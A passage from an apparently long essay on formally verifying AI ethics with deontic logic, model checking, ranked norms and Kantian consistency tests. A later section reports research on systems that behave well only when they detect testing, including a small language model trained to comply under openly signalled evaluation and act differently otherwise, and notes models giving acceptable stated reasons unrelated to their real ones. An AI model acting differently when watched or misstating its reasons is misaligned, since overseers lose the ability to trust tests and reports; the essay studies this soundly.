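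Dennis and colleagues then used model checking, in which a program tests a property in every state that a model of the system can reach. In their scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on and fails to give way. Each evasive plan could succeed or fail in the model, so the check covered every order in which the agent might have to try them. The researchers proved that whenever the agent's chosen plan broke a norm, every plan it had not yet tried broke one at least as serious. The model had 54 states, and each of the four properties took less than half a minute to check.

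This guarantee covers every case in the model, which no number of test flights could do, but it is narrow. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) say that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Those beliefs include the planner's list of what each plan puts at risk, and in the earlier paper the researchers wrote these lists by hand for each scenario. If a planner overlooks the member of staff beside the runway, the proof still holds and the aircraft may turn right.

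An apparent slip in the earlier paper shows how much the agent's choice depends on the ranking. The text gives a collision with a manned aircraft the highest rank, but the printed program for the same scenario reverses the four ranks. An agent using the printed numbers would continue straight into the other aircraft, and a model checker would correctly confirm that this was the best plan under that ranking.

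Bremner, Dennis and colleagues extended the method to physical robots in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. Their robot simulates what will happen next, so it can also step in when doing nothing would let someone come to harm. The researchers verified its decision module against Asimov's three laws of robotics, which they chose because they are familiar, not because they consider them a workable code. They write that in an unpredictable world "we cannot show that an agent always does the right thing", only that it acts for the right reasons.

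### Supervising an agent that learns

A model checker could examine these agents because programmers wrote their decision rules by hand. A reinforcement-learning agent has no hand-written decision rules. Neufeld's solution is a separate module, the Normative Supervisor, which translates the agent's situation, its possible actions and the norms into a deontic logic that allows exceptions and priorities. A theorem prover then tests each action. An action violates the norms if the prover can derive an obligation that is unmet if the agent takes that action.

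Neufeld uses these verdicts in two ways. In the first, the supervisor removes every action that violates the norms before the agent chooses, or recommends the lesser evil if no actions remain. In the second, the agent receives a penalty for violations during training. Neufeld tested both methods on agents playing simple computer games under various sets of norms, and found that both were effective but flawed and that they worked best together.

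It makes sense to combine the filter with penalties. The filter proves whether each action is permitted in the current situation, but it doesn't look ahead, so an agent can take a series of permitted actions and end up where everything it can do is forbidden. Penalties can teach the agent to avoid such situations, but they don't guarantee that it will. The dissertation also covers only obligations that apply at every moment when their condition is true, such as wearing a helmet whenever one rides a bicycle. It leaves out obligations to get something done eventually, such as going shopping when one's spouse asks.

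### Formal Raising

Drechsler and Plump propose to use ranked norms throughout the development of an AI model, and call this Formal Raising. Each norm in their framework has a violation predicate, which says whether an action breaks it, a priority, and a mark that shows whether it is a strict rule. For an action a, the definitions are:

- vᵢ(a) = 1 if a violates norm i, and 0 if it does not
- V_Π(a) = the sum of vᵢ(a) over all norms with priority Π

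To compare two actions, the program starts at the highest priority and moves down until the sums differ. The action with fewer violations at that level ranks higher. The example priorities are 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 70 for respecting autonomy, 50 for truthfulness, 40 for privacy and 30 for keeping commitments. Only the order of these numbers matters, so protecting life does not count twice as much as truthfulness.

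Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is:

| Norm | Tell the truth | Give false information |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of life (100) | violated | satisfied |
| Truthfulness (50) | satisfied | violated |

The actions differ at priority 100, so the program ranks the lie higher. The exception for lies that save a life comes from this comparison rather than from a separate rule, and the program still records that the lie violates truthfulness. In the same way, it would disclose confidential information to prevent serious harm. The rules stay short because nobody has to list the exceptions to each one. An organization that cares more about privacy can change one number without changing the rest.

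If two actions have the same number of violations at every level, the program reports that they are tied under the norms. It can then ask a person, or its developers can add a norm. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary choice would give "a false impression of ethical certainty", and they want to use the undecided cases for further training.

The framework can also compare sequences of actions. One norm requires assistance within two steps after the system detects a threat to someone's life. A sequence that protects a patient's privacy but brings no help violates this norm, so the program ranks it below one that discloses only what is necessary and brings help in time.

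Because a violation predicate is either 0 or 1, the definitions treat endangering one person the same as endangering a thousand. If one plan endangers a thousand people without a lie and another endangers one person but involves a lie, the two tie on life. The program then chooses by truthfulness and, all else equal, endangers the thousand. Dennis and colleagues' ranking also doesn't account for how seriously a plan violates each norm.

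Strict rules can lead to similar trouble. They override all priorities, and in the example settings non-discrimination is strict but protection of life is not. An action that discriminates but saves someone's life therefore ranks below one that lets the person die without discriminating. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the strict rule only with a case where obeying it causes a minor inconvenience.

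They acknowledge that a fixed order may be too rigid, and they suggest thresholds, degrees of risk and priorities that depend on context. Each would fix some bad verdicts but make the program's choices harder to predict from its list of norms. Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, which Neufeld retells, imagines what can happen when norms have adjustable strengths. A robot receives a weakly worded order to fetch selenium, but its makers have given it an unusually strong drive to protect itself. The order and the drive balance exactly, so the robot keeps circling the selenium. Formal Raising so far consists of a small program with constructed examples and a plan for using it in training, so there is no evidence on how well it works for a language model.

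### Proofs about COMPAS and a loan system

The examples so far are imaginary or come from laboratories. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) examines two systems that make predictions about people: COMPAS, which estimates the risk that someone will commit another crime, and a system that predicts whether a loan should be approved. Priya and Rao combined standard deontic logic with temporal logic, which let them write that a system ought always to remain fair. They formalized several ethical properties this way and used an automated theorem prover to test whether the systems satisfied them. Both systems failed some key properties concerning fairness and non-discrimination, and satisfied others.

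Failed checks are more informative than passed ones. A single counterexample refutes a rule that is supposed to hold in every case, and Priya and Rao's method produces counterexamples that developers can examine. A passed check shows only that the system has the property as the researchers defined it. Under one of their example rules, a system with access to a person's gender should not base decisions explicitly on it. A loan system could follow this rule and still disadvantage women by using information that correlates with gender, such as gaps in employment.

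The proofs also depend on data about the systems' predictions, so a system could behave differently with other applicants. Priya and Rao specify properties of a whole system rather than of individual decisions, so their results do not show whether COMPAS treated a particular defendant fairly. They say their framework could in principle extend to language models, but they have not shown this. It would be considerably harder, because both of these systems sort people into categories, while a language model produces text that someone would have to classify before any of these properties could apply.

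### Ross's paradox

Standard deontic logic also supports some inferences that nobody would accept in ordinary life. The simplest example is Ross's paradox, which starts from an obligation to mail a letter:

1. O(mail).
2. mail → (mail or burn). This is a truth of logic.
3. O(mail → (mail or burn)). From line 2, by necessitation.
4. O(mail or burn). From lines 1 and 3, by distribution.

So anyone who ought to mail the letter also ought to mail it or burn it, and burning it fulfills this second obligation. This is harmless in a checker that looks only for violations, because burning the letter still violates the obligation in line 1. It is a problem for a checker that gives credit for every obligation an agent fulfills, or for a system that passes the instruction in line 4 to another program without the one in line 1.

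### Chisholm's paradox

A more damaging problem comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1963. Bringsjord and colleagues present a medical version, in which s stands for "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to operate":

1. O(s). Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
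3. ¬s → O(¬t). If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. He does not perform it.

These sentences could easily all be true, but standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from them:

5. O(s) → O(t). From line 2, by distribution.
6. O(t). From lines 1 and 5.
7. O(¬t). From lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O(¬t). From line 6, by the no-conflict axiom.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. By explosion, a solver will now confirm that any action whatsoever is permitted.

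Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a rule for what to do once someone has broken another norm. Any serious ethical code needs such rules. For example, people who break a promise should apologize, and a company that leaks its customers' data should tell them. A checker that can't handle these rules will fail when something has already gone wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues list this problem among the main threats to their proposal, because even a robot that never breaks a norm will work with people who do.

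### Repairs and their costs

Dropping the no-conflict axiom removes the contradiction between lines 6 and 7, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains, the two lines still entail that everything is obligatory. In an ideal world, t would have to be both true and false, and anything follows from a contradiction. Everything is therefore also forbidden, so Jones can't use the rules to decide what to do.

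Another remedy is to write the second sentence as s → O(t), which blocks the step to line 5. But in classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Jones does not operate, so s → O(t) is true whether or not anyone laid down that norm, and so is "if Jones operates, he ought to rob the patient". O(s) and O(¬t) also entail O(s and ¬t), so Jones ought to operate without telling the patient.

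**Conditional obligation.** Many logicians instead treat "t is obligatory given s" as a basic notion, written O(t | s). This avoids the problems of the ordinary "if", but one must decide when a conditional obligation becomes an unconditional one. Two principles look reasonable:

- From O(t | s) and the fact s, infer O(t).
- From O(t | s) and O(s), infer O(t).

Applying the first principle to the fact that Jones does not operate gives O(¬t). Applying the second to his obligation to operate gives O(t), so accepting both principles without restriction brings the contradiction back. One proposal is to apply the first principle only once the condition is settled. While Jones can still operate, he ought to do so and to tell the patient that he will, but once it is too late to operate, he ought not to tell the patient that.

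The program then needs information about what is settled, and it matters who decides this. In a system by the logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones, what counts as settled depends partly on what the agent has decided. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an agent could escape an action-guiding obligation just by deciding not to fulfill it. That would be especially bad in an AI system that makes its own plans.

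**Input/output logic.** David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced this approach in 2000. It treats norms as rules that take facts as input and produce obligations as output, rather than as statements that are true or false. The three norms about Jones become "always: s", "given s: t" and "given ¬s: ¬t". If the input is ¬s, applying all three would produce s, t and ¬t. To prevent this, a constrained version of the logic keeps as many norms as it can without producing an output that conflicts with the input or with itself. It sets aside "always: s", since Jones has not operated, and the remaining norms produce ¬t, which is the right advice.

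The drawback is that the obligation to operate disappears from the output, so the program needs a separate record that Jones violated it. In other cases, there may be several ways to restore consistency, and someone has to decide whether the program should accept obligations that result from any of them or only those that result from all of them.

**Priorities and counting violations.** A program can also avoid deriving obligations and simply count how many norms each option breaks, as Formal Raising does. With equal priorities, the count for Jones is:

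| What Jones does | Norms he breaks | Count |
|---|---|---|
| operates and tells the patient | none | 0 |
| operates without telling the patient | 2 | 1 |
| does not operate and says nothing | 1 | 1 |
| does not operate but says that he will | 1 and 3 | 2 |

While all four options are open, the program recommends operating and telling the patient. When only the last two remain, it recommends saying nothing. Both answers are right, and the program still records that Jones broke the first norm. But it can only compare options that someone has listed, and it does not prove in general what anyone ought to do. The result can also depend on how people divide the norms, since splitting one rule into two makes breaking it count double.

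Some logics use priorities differently and let one norm defeat another, as in the defeasible deontic logic that Neufeld uses. This works well for exceptions, such as the ambulance at the red light. It fits Jones's case less well, because he has failed in his duty to operate and nothing has overridden that duty. A system that doesn't distinguish the two cases may treat a violation as an exception.

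Neufeld also defines a weaker kind of compliance, under which an agent may break a norm as long as it fulfills the corresponding contrary-to-duty obligation, the duty that applies once the norm is broken. This works for library fines, where paying settles the matter. But if the duty after seriously harming someone is to apologize, an agent that repeatedly harmed people would still count as compliant as long as it apologized each time.

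Computing time also limits the choice of logic. According to Neufeld, many of the more expressive deontic logics take a lot of computing time to reason with, and few have a usable theorem prover.

### Conflicts in a real specification

The no-conflict axiom assumes that a code never makes incompatible demands, but long documents written by committees often do. Companies that build language models write such documents to describe how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification public at the time. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, a competitor, or were in its fellowship program.

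The researchers started from a list of more than 3,000 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and had language models write more than 410,000 scenarios, each a request in which two of the values conflict. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and another model rated how strongly each answer favored each value on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers measured disagreement between the models by the standard deviation of these ratings. They reasoned that unclear or conflicting instructions leave models free to develop different habits, so disagreement should reveal weak points in a specification.

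To test this, three language models judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, and the majority decided. In the table, an answer fails if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row is based on 1,000 scenarios:

| Scenarios | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
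| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could have followed them. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found conflicts between the principle "assume best intentions" and restrictions meant to prevent harm. When someone asks for risky information that also has legitimate research uses, helping violates the restrictions and refusing violates the principle.

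The five models can share a mistake, so failure by all of them does not prove that the rules conflict. In one case, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Their refusal conflicted with the specification's instructions to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The specification also contained a similar example, in which the model should help a tobacco company with a business plan without moral comment. An essay that followed these instructions might have passed.

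The judges also add uncertainty, since pairs of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the curriculum because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet held that leaving out established theories violated the requirement to be factually accurate. Both readings are defensible, which suggests that the document needs to specify whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate.

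The study did not use a solver, but its clearest conflicts are of a kind that a solver could find. In a simplified form, the two principles might read:

- no sign of bad intent → O(help)
- could cause serious harm → O(¬help)

These norms are consistent by themselves, as the three leave rules were. They conflict only when a request could cause serious harm and shows no sign of bad intent. A solver searching for such a case will find one immediately, without anyone generating hundreds of thousands of scenarios. It can also prove that no answer satisfies both norms in that case, whereas seeing five answers fail doesn't rule out that another would succeed.

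Translation is again the difficult part. "Assume best intentions" does not define what counts as a sign of bad intent, and the definition a translator chooses may create or hide a conflict. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a language model could draft formal norms from policy documents. Software would then check the norms for contradictions and redundancy, and human experts would approve the result. Even an imperfect translation is useful for finding conflicts, because a person can read each reported conflict in ordinary language and judge whether it is real. If it is, the company can rank the two norms, narrow one or add an example before a model has to choose between them in a conversation with a user.

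## Why compliance with stated norms does not show that the values are right

Two clinics have each given their AI assistant one rule about confidential information:

- Clinic A: disclosure would prevent serious harm → O(disclose)
- Clinic B: the patient has not consented → O(¬disclose)

A patient tells the assistant that he has epileptic seizures, that he drives a school bus, and that nobody may tell his employer. Each rule is consistent with these facts. Under Clinic A's rule the assistant ought to tell the employer, and under Clinic B's rule it ought not to. A solver will confirm that each conclusion follows from that clinic's rule. Given both rules, the solver will report that they conflict in this case, but its result gives no basis for choosing between them.

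Drechsler and Plump, who proposed the Formal Raising framework of ranked norms, acknowledge that two institutions can run their program with different priorities and get different decisions. They write that formalization "exposes but cannot settle normative disagreement". A proof of compliance shows only that an action is right if the norms are right. Even with a perfect solver and a perfect translation, the action can be wrong because the norms are bad or incomplete, because their terms hide a moral judgment, or because following their wording defeats their purpose.

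### Complying and still doing wrong

A robot that follows Asimov's three laws shows how a system can comply with bad norms. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a check on such a robot's decision module. The researchers gave the module two or three candidate tasks, ranked in every possible way under each law. A model checker confirmed that whenever the robot chose a task that broke the third law, which requires it to protect itself, every other task broke the first or the second. But the second law requires a robot to obey human beings, without specifying which ones, unless this would harm someone. A robot that follows the laws correctly will destroy itself if a passer-by orders it to walk into a river, and this would pass the check. Dennis and Fisher say the check did not establish whether the laws matched the values of the people concerned.

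The fake doctor's note example in AWS's documentation shows how norms can be incomplete. If the school's policy contains only the rule "hasDoctorsNote → lateAllowed", a student who writes that her note is fake gets the same verdict as a student with a real one. AWS also scores how accurately the formulas represent the source document, but these formulas could score perfectly because a homework policy may never mention fake notes.

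A checker could report the words it failed to translate. That would catch this student, but not one who leaves out the word "fake". Adding a variable for genuine notes helps only if someone also adds a rule that uses it. There is always more to add. For example, whoever wrote the policy also assumed that the note is about this student and that nobody bribed the doctor.

Hidden moral judgments are harder to spot because the norm itself can look fine. One of Drechsler and Plump's norms forbids manipulation. In their example, an assistant can either steer a user with misleading emotional pressure or present the facts, make a recommendation and leave the decision to the user. The program ranks the second option higher, which is easy because the pressure is already described as misleading. A harder case is a message telling a smoker, "If you don't stop, your daughter may grow up without a father."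 The message is true and relevant, and it is meant to frighten him. Someone has to tell the program whether it is manipulative, and after that the program only has to look up a priority. Drechsler and Plump define manipulation as willfully distorting another person's judgment, but someone still has to decide whether frightening the smoker distorts his.

Even people who define a word like "autonomy" exactly can disagree about what respecting it requires. In one scenario, a system reminds a patient to take medicine that would make the patient a little more comfortable, the patient refuses, and the system must decide whether to notify a supervisor. Anderson and Anderson, who built early machine-ethics systems, scored notifying +1 for the benefit and −2 for violating the patient's autonomy, so their system does not notify the supervisor. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine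 Ethics*, object that notifying doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. The patient may prefer that the supervisor not know, but Hooker and Kim count something as a violation of autonomy only if it interferes with a person's plans of action. By that definition, notifying does not violate autonomy, and since it does some good, their principles favor it. The facts are the same and the logic is correct in both analyses, so the system's choice depends on the definition of "autonomy".

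### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher discovered in their own software how following the wording of a rule can defeat its purpose. They were programming a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad consequences. In their version, an action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

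1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

There is a fire in the house at night. The program gives people's safety a value of +10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because they use electricity. Turning on the lights and evacuating has a total value of +9. But people need the lights on to see their way out, so a slightly bad consequence is the means to a very good one. Condition 4 forbids this, so the program does not evacuate the house. In the simplified version that Dennis and Fisher print, the plan also breaks condition 2, because the program lists the lights being on as an intended consequence of switching them on.

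Dennis and Fisher use this case to argue against a common proposal for making such systems correct. Developers would ask the stakeholders (the people the system serves or affects) for their values, write these down as explicit rules, and have the stakeholders approve the result. In this case, the stakeholders would have seen a respected principle, two sensible values and a few common-sense facts about lights and evacuations. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem, particularly those without training in logic. The developers missed it too, and afterwards could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of the lights being on, so that the lights are no longer a bad means.

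They propose proving two kinds of property instead of relying on approval:

- **The program applies its ethical theory correctly.** For example, it always chooses the least unethical option according to the theory. The check on Asimov's laws was of this kind.
- **The theory gives the right results in particular scenarios.** For example, the smart home always chooses to evacuate in a fire, by day or by night and whatever else is true. An aircraft making an emergency landing uses a public road only if no empty field is available.

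The smart home would have passed a check of the first kind, because it applied the principle correctly. Only a scenario exposes the mistake. But someone has to think of the scenario and decide the right action, so these checks also depend on moral judgment. That judgment is much easier, though, since people who have never heard of double effect can agree that a burning house should be evacuated. Where people disagree, as they do about many trolley problems, there is no agreed result to check against. Dennis and Fisher present their two kinds of property as first steps. They also suggest that a system that learns its users' values could keep testing itself against standard scenarios and flag preferences that conflict with ordinary ethics.

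### Can consistency supply the values?

All of this assumes that values must come from somewhere other than logic, which many Kantian ethicists deny. Kant held that people should act only on principles they could also will as laws for everyone. If wrongdoing always involves a principle that contradicts itself when willed as a law for everyone, a machine could detect it without a list of values. Hooker and Kim find this attractive because they distrust moral intuition. They cite evidence that irrelevant details influence people's intuitions, and that professional ethicists do little better than anyone else.

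Their generalization principle rests on the following argument:

1. An action, unlike a reflex, has reasons. It therefore has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", or C(a) ⇒ A(a) for an agent a.
2. Whether reasons justify an action cannot depend on who the agent is. If they justify it for me, they justify it for everyone to whom they apply.
3. When I choose an action for certain reasons, I am therefore choosing it for everyone who has those reasons.
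4. So I must be able to believe, without being irrational, that my reasons could still apply if everyone who had them did the same.

In symbols, the action passes only if

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

where P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that".

Hooker and Kim apply this test to a man who steals a watch from an open display. His reasons are that he wants a new watch and can get away with stealing one. If everyone stole watches for these reasons, the shop would put them under glass and install a security system, and he could no longer get away with it. One of his reasons would then be false, so the theft fails the test.

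Hooker and Kim's test offers a reply to Hegel's objection that Kant's formula is empty. Hegel argued that a world without property contains no contradiction, so theft is inconsistent only for someone who already believes in property. (*Empty, Useless, and Dangerous* finds three connected objections in Hegel's passage and examines Kantian replies to each.) In Hooker and Kim's test, the theft conflicts with the thief's own reasons, whether or not he believes in property.

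Still, whether an action passes the test is partly a question of fact, as Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) say in *Taking Principles Seriously*. Here, one might settle it by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. The result therefore depends on how well the victim can prevent theft. If a village shop couldn't afford glass or cameras and stayed open anyway, the thief could still get away with stealing when theft was widespread, and his plan would pass. Kim and colleagues could reply that passing is not enough. They treat the principle as a necessary condition, alongside respecting autonomy and maximizing utility, and they don't claim that the three are exhaustive. But then the test can't establish that an action is right, even if it can show that some actions are wrong.

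Kim and colleagues accept that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a moral conclusion. Their own argument must therefore contain a moral premise, presumably that one ought not to act on reasons that fail the test. Christine Korsgaard, a well-known defender of Kant, argues that we can't say what contradicts a rational will until we know what a rational will necessarily contains. A solver would need to be given that content as premises.

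### Which reason did the agent act on?

Elizabeth Anscombe objected in 1958 that Kant's test is useless unless one first settles how to describe the action. Hooker and Kim provide a good example themselves. An ambulance driver is late for an appointment with his boss, so he turns on the siren and lights although there is no emergency. The result depends on how one states his reasons:

| Reasons | If every driver acted on them | Result |
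|---|---|---|
| He is late for an appointment with his boss, traffic is heavy, and he can get away with it | This happens so rarely that nobody would crack down | passes |
| It is important to be on time, he will be late without the siren, and he can get away with it | The city would start monitoring drivers | fails |

Hooker and Kim reply that the reasons must be as general as the ones the driver actually acts on. If he would also use the siren when late to pick up his children from day care, the appointment with his boss was only an instance of his real reason, and the second description is the correct one. This is a good answer to people who add details just to pass the test. But it doesn't cover a driver who would use the siren only for an appointment with his boss. His narrow description is accurate and passes the test, although his conduct is hardly better than the other driver's.

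The reply also makes the test depend on knowing the agent's real reasons. Hooker and Kim treat the human programmer as the agent, and leave it to people to identify the correct description. The test would be much harder to apply to reasons that a language model writes for itself because, as the hint experiments showed, a model can state an acceptable reason when something else produced its answer.

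Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, prevents tailoring by leaving out circumstances. In Olson's logic, a maxim (Kant's term for the principle on which someone acts) consists only of an action and a purpose. Suppose Karli wants money to travel, and considers getting it from her friend Jan by falsely promising to repay her. The logic replaces the names with variables, which gives the law that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to someone. If everyone did this, Jan would not believe the promise and Karli would not get the money, so the maxim fails. Karli can't rescue it by adding a circumstance, such as that today is Tuesday. But some circumstances matter morally. Breaking into a cabin to get warm is easier to justify in a blizzard than on a mild evening. Olson agrees that context matters, but leaves how to include it safely to future work.

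The test can also reject harmless actions. One example in *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) is the maxim "I'll withdraw all my savings on April 15th". Not everyone could do this at once, because banks don't keep that much cash. The proposed remedy is to state such maxims more carefully, for instance by adding a condition, and the article argues that this does not allow bad maxims to pass in other cases. Someone still has to judge which conditions are appropriate.

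There is a further choice to make, because philosophers disagree about what "contradiction" means here. Olson describes three readings:

- **Logical:** nobody could even conceive of the action in a world where everyone did it. This condemns false promises, because the practice of promising would not exist. It doesn't condemn murder, which requires no such practice.
- **Teleological:** the action would conflict with purposes that rational agents have by nature, such as happiness.
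- **Practical:** the action would no longer achieve its purpose. Murdering someone for money would be pointless if everyone else would then murder the murderer for it.

Olson adopts the practical reading, partly because it handles violent actions without extra assumptions. But this counts as an advantage only if we already know that murder is wrong. So the choice of test depends partly on a moral judgment from outside the test.

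### Coherent but mistaken

Philosophers often adjust their principles to fit their judgments about particular cases, and John Rawls defended the practice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). They start with the judgments they are most confident about and look for principles that explain them. If a principle and a judgment clash, they revise whichever seems less secure, and they continue until everything fits. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Dennis and Fisher did something similar with the smart home. They were certain that the home should evacuate, so they looked for a mistake in how they had described the lights.

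A consistency check helps at every stage of this process by finding the clashes. The standard objection is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. A slave owner might hold principles about natural rank that agree with all his judgments about how to treat the people he owns. A solver given those beliefs would return "sat". Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that making beliefs more coherent does not justify them unless some of them were credible to begin with.

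Defenders of Rawls reply that the starting points are not arbitrary, because Rawls counts only judgments that people make under good conditions, such as when they are calm and have no personal stake in the answer. In the more demanding version of the method, people must also take into account rival moral theories and what is known about people and societies, so the slave owner would have to consider abolitionists' arguments. This makes a coherent but terrible view harder to maintain, though not impossible. Rawls later made a more modest claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, his political theory does not depend on any claim about which moral view is correct.

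In *Morality as consistency in living*, a response to Korsgaard, Allan Gibbard (1999) discussed an extreme case of a coherent but terrible view, the "ideally coherent Caligula". This imaginary version of the Roman emperor judges that he has reason to torture people for fun, and none of his other beliefs or aims conflict with that. He is a problem for constructivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the view that moral and other normative truths depend on what rational agents would agree to.

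In Sharon Street's version of constructivism, people's reasons follow from their own judgments, but people can still be wrong about their reasons. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* recounts two of Street's examples. Someone who judges that she must get to Rome immediately has a reason to take a plane, even if she doesn't realize that nothing else is fast enough. Someone who wants both a long life and a bowl of chili that contains nuts, to which she is allergic, ought not to eat it, because her judgment about a long life has far more support from the other things she cares about. Caligula, who values torturing people, can also be mistaken about his means. But none of his judgments count against the torture itself, so he seems to have a reason to do it.

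Korsgaard and other Kantians reply that such a Caligula is impossible. They argue that anyone who values anything at all is committed to valuing other people, so his view must contain a contradiction he has overlooked. Moral realists, who hold that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, say that he is coherent but wrong. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture, though other people would have reasons of their own to stop him.

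Street also challenges realists. If moral truth is independent of our attitudes, Caligula could be as sure as we are that he has found it, and so could a person who lives to count blades of grass. Assuming that we are the ones who got it right is like assuming that we won the New York Lottery without having seen the results. The blog post *moral lottery* (2011) replies that the main problem with this analogy is that all lottery tickets have the same chance of winning, while a realist doesn't have to consider "torture is good" as likely as "torture is bad". Street could ask where the realist gets those odds, if not from the judgments in dispute.

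A consistency checker could find an inconsistency in Caligula's norms only if the Kantian reply is right, and someone would still have to supply the premise about what valuing anything commits a person to. If the realists or Street are right, a checker that finds his norms consistent is correct.

Decent people can easily fail the same check. Someone who believes that one must always keep a promise and always help a person in danger will eventually have to break a promise to help someone. Given these norms and the facts of that case, a solver will report a conflict, while Caligula passes. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* makes a related point against Street. A diner who judges both that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and that she ought to choose the salad over the soup is plainly confused. On Street's view, neither counts as a genuine judgment, so she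 has no reason to choose either dish, but surely she still has some reason to eat each of them. A contradiction in someone's values is a good reason to revise them, but it does not make them worthless.

### What compliance shows about a system's aims

Even if a system's written norms are right, and it has obeyed them in every test, it may not have the aims that the norms express. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to reach a goal on a grid with deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, guardrails surround the bridge across the lava. In real use, they are there only half the time. Three different agents could pass every test:

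- one that avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails
- one that relies on the guardrails to find its way, and fails without them
- one that also wants to take as few steps as possible, and follows the safe path only if it sees guardrails

Santos-Grueiro's general result rests on three assumptions:

1. The tester observes the system in only a limited set of situations.
2. The system's behavior can depend on cues that tend to accompany testing.
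3. At least two possible sets of aims lead to the same behavior in every tested situation and to different behavior elsewhere.

No test of behavior in those situations can then show which of these aims the system has. The probability of any test transcript depends on what the tester does and how the system responds. Both sets of aims produce the same responses, so any given transcript is equally likely under either, and no method of analyzing transcripts can identify the system's aims better than guessing. Using a solver to judge compliance does not help, because the solver would receive the same transcripts.

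The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the result is only as important as that assumption is plausible. It is quite plausible for large language models, since many different networks can behave identically on any finite set of examples. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model, as an example, to comply when a prompt openly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. Testing is still useful, as Santos-Grueiro stresses. Tests can find failures and show how a system behaves in the situations they cover.

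Making tests resemble real use helps, and Santos-Grueiro gives a formula for how much:

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

V is the largest difference between testing and real use in how likely the system is to act in any given way. I(Z; R) is the mutual information between what the system observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how well it could tell testing from real use. If it can't tell them apart, I is zero and its behavior must be the same in both. If the guardrails are the only cue in the lava example, I is about 0.22 and the formula limits V to 0.66. The agent that looks for guardrails always takes the safe path in tests and does so half the time in real use, so its V is 0.5. Even when I is zero, an agent that misbehaves once in a million runs will almost certainly pass 1,000 tests.

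The theorem is about what one can infer from compliance, and compliance can also be enforced. A gate that checks every tool call, like the one in *LEANGUARD*, blocks forbidden calls whatever the system's aims, but it can enforce only written norms. A system that does not share the purpose behind those norms could pursue its own aims through any action they fail to cover, so a missing variable or a badly worded rule would do more damage than in a system that shares that purpose.

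### What consistency still contributes

Consistency checks can make arguments about values more precise. If the two clinics think they disagree about privacy in general, a solver can show them that their rules conflict only when disclosure would prevent serious harm and the patient has not consented, so they need to discuss only that case.

Formal tests can also separate questions of fact from questions of value. Kim and colleagues consider a rule that lets ambulances use their sirens on every trip, even when there is no emergency. The rule fails the generalization test if other drivers would start to ignore sirens. Two people who disagree about the rule may therefore disagree only about how drivers would react, which is an empirical question.

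Formalization can also expose gaps in a principle. While automating Kant's test in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) found that the test cannot hold for badly formed maxims such as "I will do X when X for reason X". Singh therefore restricted the test to well-formed maxims, and argues that badly formed ones are the wrong kind of principle to evaluate because they can't guide action.

Some moral positions fail such checks. A manager may think that worries about leaks entitle her to read her employees' messages but don't entitle her own boss to read hers. She has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or give up one of these judgments. Logic doesn't determine which one, and she could become consistent by deciding that every boss may read employees' messages. The builders of the smart home had a similar choice. Their principle, their description of the lights and their belief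 that the house should evacuate could not all be right, but they could have restored consistency by giving up the belief instead of changing the description.

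## Classical logic when information is incomplete and rules have exceptions

Ryanair's refund policy begins with a broad rule, under which passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later it lists special circumstances in which they do, for example if the airline refused to let them board. When An and colleagues ran this document through ARc, Amazon's tool for checking answers against a policy, the two passages became two separate formulas:

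- No-show rule: (operated ∧ ¬travelled) → ¬refund
- Denied-boarding rule: deniedBoarding → refund

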